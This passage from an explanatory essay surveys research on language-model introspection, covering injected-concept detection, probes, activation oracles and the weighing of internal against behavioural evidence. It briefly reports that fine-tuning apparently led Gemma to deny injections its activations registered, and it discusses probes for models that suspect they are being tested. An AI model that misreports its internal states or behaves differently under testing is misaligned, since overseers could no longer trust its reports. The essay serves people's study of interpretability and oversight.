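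Singh and colleagues also object that a simple classifier can match models' predictions about themselves using only the input words. In one experiment they examined, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the activations the sentences produced in a model. They then showed the model some of the labeled sentences and asked it to label new ones. When Singh and colleagues tried labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always giving the most common label.

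An experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had a similar weakness. They gave models a prompt that contradicted a known fact, such as one that gave Rome as the capital of France, and measured how strongly each model's activations favoured the true answer. They sorted the results into three categories and asked each model to predict which category its result fell into. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the two relevant names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

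### How a model detects an injection

A model that tends to say "yes" could report some injections without detecting them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore asks the model *where* the injection was, which a habit of saying "yes" can't answer. Researchers label ten places in a prompt, alter the activations at one of them or at none, and ask for the label. The text is the same whether or not they alter anything, so the wording can't reveal the answer.

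Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma3-27B detects injections. They found that components late in the model, which they call *gates*, push it towards answering "No" by default. Hundreds of thousands of earlier components each respond to particular kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "Yes".

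The researchers tested this by changing the gates. When they injected a concept but returned the most important gates to their normal level, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but set the gates as an injection would have set them, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. These results show that the report depends on an internal process that responds to the injection, and they are much better evidence of grounding than the report alone. Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate components, so a model can correctly detect an injection and still name the wrong concept.

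This doesn't settle the dispute with Singh and colleagues. Components that respond to many kinds of disturbance look a lot like a general detector of irregularity, and the study didn't test prompts that make a model obsessive. Singh and colleagues cite the study as a first step towards the evidence they want.

The study also shows how much training affects a model's reports. Before fine-tuning, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the fine-tuned model, removing the internal direction involved in refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. Fine-tuning had apparently trained the model to answer "No" even when its activations contained evidence for "Yes", which fits Petruzella's suspicion of models' denials.

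In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. This raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they also gave the model a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. In both cases, the later layers contained signs of the injection that faded just before the output.

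In a reply to Singh and colleagues, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only "intervention reporting". They leave open whether their model could tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. Their results also depend heavily on wording. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Testing a model's self-reports with one prompt would therefore show little about how reliable they are with another.

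### What certifies the tools

Anyone who uses a probe to check a model's explanation is relying on the probe's accuracy. Aoki and colleagues used probes to read features such as whether a model represented a sentence as positive, and the probes were right 73.1% of the time on average. Suppose a probe for whether a model suspects it is being tested were right 73.1% of the time, both for models that suspect this and for models that don't. If one model in a hundred suspected it was being tested, a model flagged by the probe would still have less than a 3% chance of being one of them.

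Even an accurate probe can mislead a researcher who leaves out control conditions. Aoki and colleagues asked models to repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score, which the researchers secretly calculated from a probe's readings. On one set of sentences, the readings became more positive over the session whether the score rewarded positive readings, rewarded negative readings, or was random. A researcher who tested only the first condition might have concluded that the models were controlling their own activations.

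The result can also depend on the tool's settings. Atkinson and colleagues turned their adapters up in seven steps. With one step, the difference in similarity between faithful and unfaithful models was only 0.06, which could easily have been chance. The difference was 0.10 with three steps, 0.31 with four, and 0.26 with seven. More steps make the estimates more accurate, and a researcher who used only one might have concluded that there was no difference.

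A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so researchers have begun training language models to describe activations in words. An *activation oracle* takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them, so the bank could ask one what made its model refuse an application. Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own computations. According to Atkinson and colleagues, this took significantly less data than training a model to explain a different one. That may be a modest form of privileged access, though a closely related model might learn just as quickly.

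These trained explainers may also give plausible explanations that don't reflect the model's computation. The oracle has probably learned from much the same text as the bank's model. If it can't interpret the activations, it may answer that the applicant's income was too low because that is the usual reason. Its agreement with the bank's model would then be very weak evidence, like agreement between two newspapers that printed the same agency report. One way to test the oracle is to ask it the same question about activations from an application that was decided for different reasons. If it gives the same answer, it is probably not getting that answer from the activations.

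An explainer may also miss states that are hard to put into words. Macar and colleagues measured how strongly each injected pattern pushed Gemma towards writing the concept's name, and found that patterns with a stronger effect tended to resemble the ones Gemma detected. If this holds more widely, a model's self-reports and tools that rely on its vocabulary may both work best on the states that are easiest to name.

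Researchers therefore need cases in which they already know the answer. They know Gregor's preferences because they chose them, and they know when a model has an injected thought because they injected it. Without such cases, they can only check a tool against its own readings, as Roxanne did with her petrol gauge. Atkinson and colleagues accept that researchers cannot validate an internal measure without a setting where the truth is available.

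Testing a tool on preferences that researchers have planted in a model is like judging a source by the claims the hearer can check. The tool will find other preferences only if they resemble the planted ones in whatever way makes the tool work. Researchers can make the test more reliable by planting many kinds of states, in different models and by different methods, and by having someone who doesn't know the answers run the tool.

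Language models also do some of the checking. A Claude model judged the answers in Lindsey's experiment. In the study by Macar and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and another Claude model labeled the components the researchers found. This is sensible when there are thousands of answers and the judgment is fairly easy, such as whether a reply mentions bread. It would be riskier to let a model judge whether another model's account of a loan decision was convincing, because the judge might prefer the same plausible reasons that people do.

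### Combining internal and behavioural evidence

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 0.5 probability that its model uses postcodes. It changes the postcode on some applications, and the result favours this hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability to 0.83. It then replaces the activations that represent the district, and the result favours the hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of 4. Together, the two tests raise the probability to 0.95, but only if they are conditionally independent.

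The behavioural test and the activation test won't be independent if the researcher tried many sets of activations and kept the one that best reproduced the behavioural result. The tests would then agree even if that result was a fluke. They are also less independent if both use the same unrepresentative applications, or if the same language model judges both. The researcher can avoid much of this by choosing the activations on one set of applications, then fixing the method before running it on another set.

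The same applies to similarity scores like those of Atkinson and colleagues, who had to sort their models by behaviour to find out whether the scores meant anything. A researcher who used those 64 models to decide what counts as a high score couldn't then treat their scores as fresh evidence about the same models. She could use the score of a model she hadn't yet tested as evidence about that model, provided it was similar enough to the 64.

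Internal and behavioural tests can also disagree without either being wrong. If a probe finds the applicant's district in the activations but changing the postcode doesn't affect the decision, the model probably has the information and doesn't use it. If changing the postcode alters the decision but the probe finds nothing, the model may represent the district in a form the probe can't detect. In that case the bank should rely on the behavioural test, because its model is treating applicants differently according to where they live.
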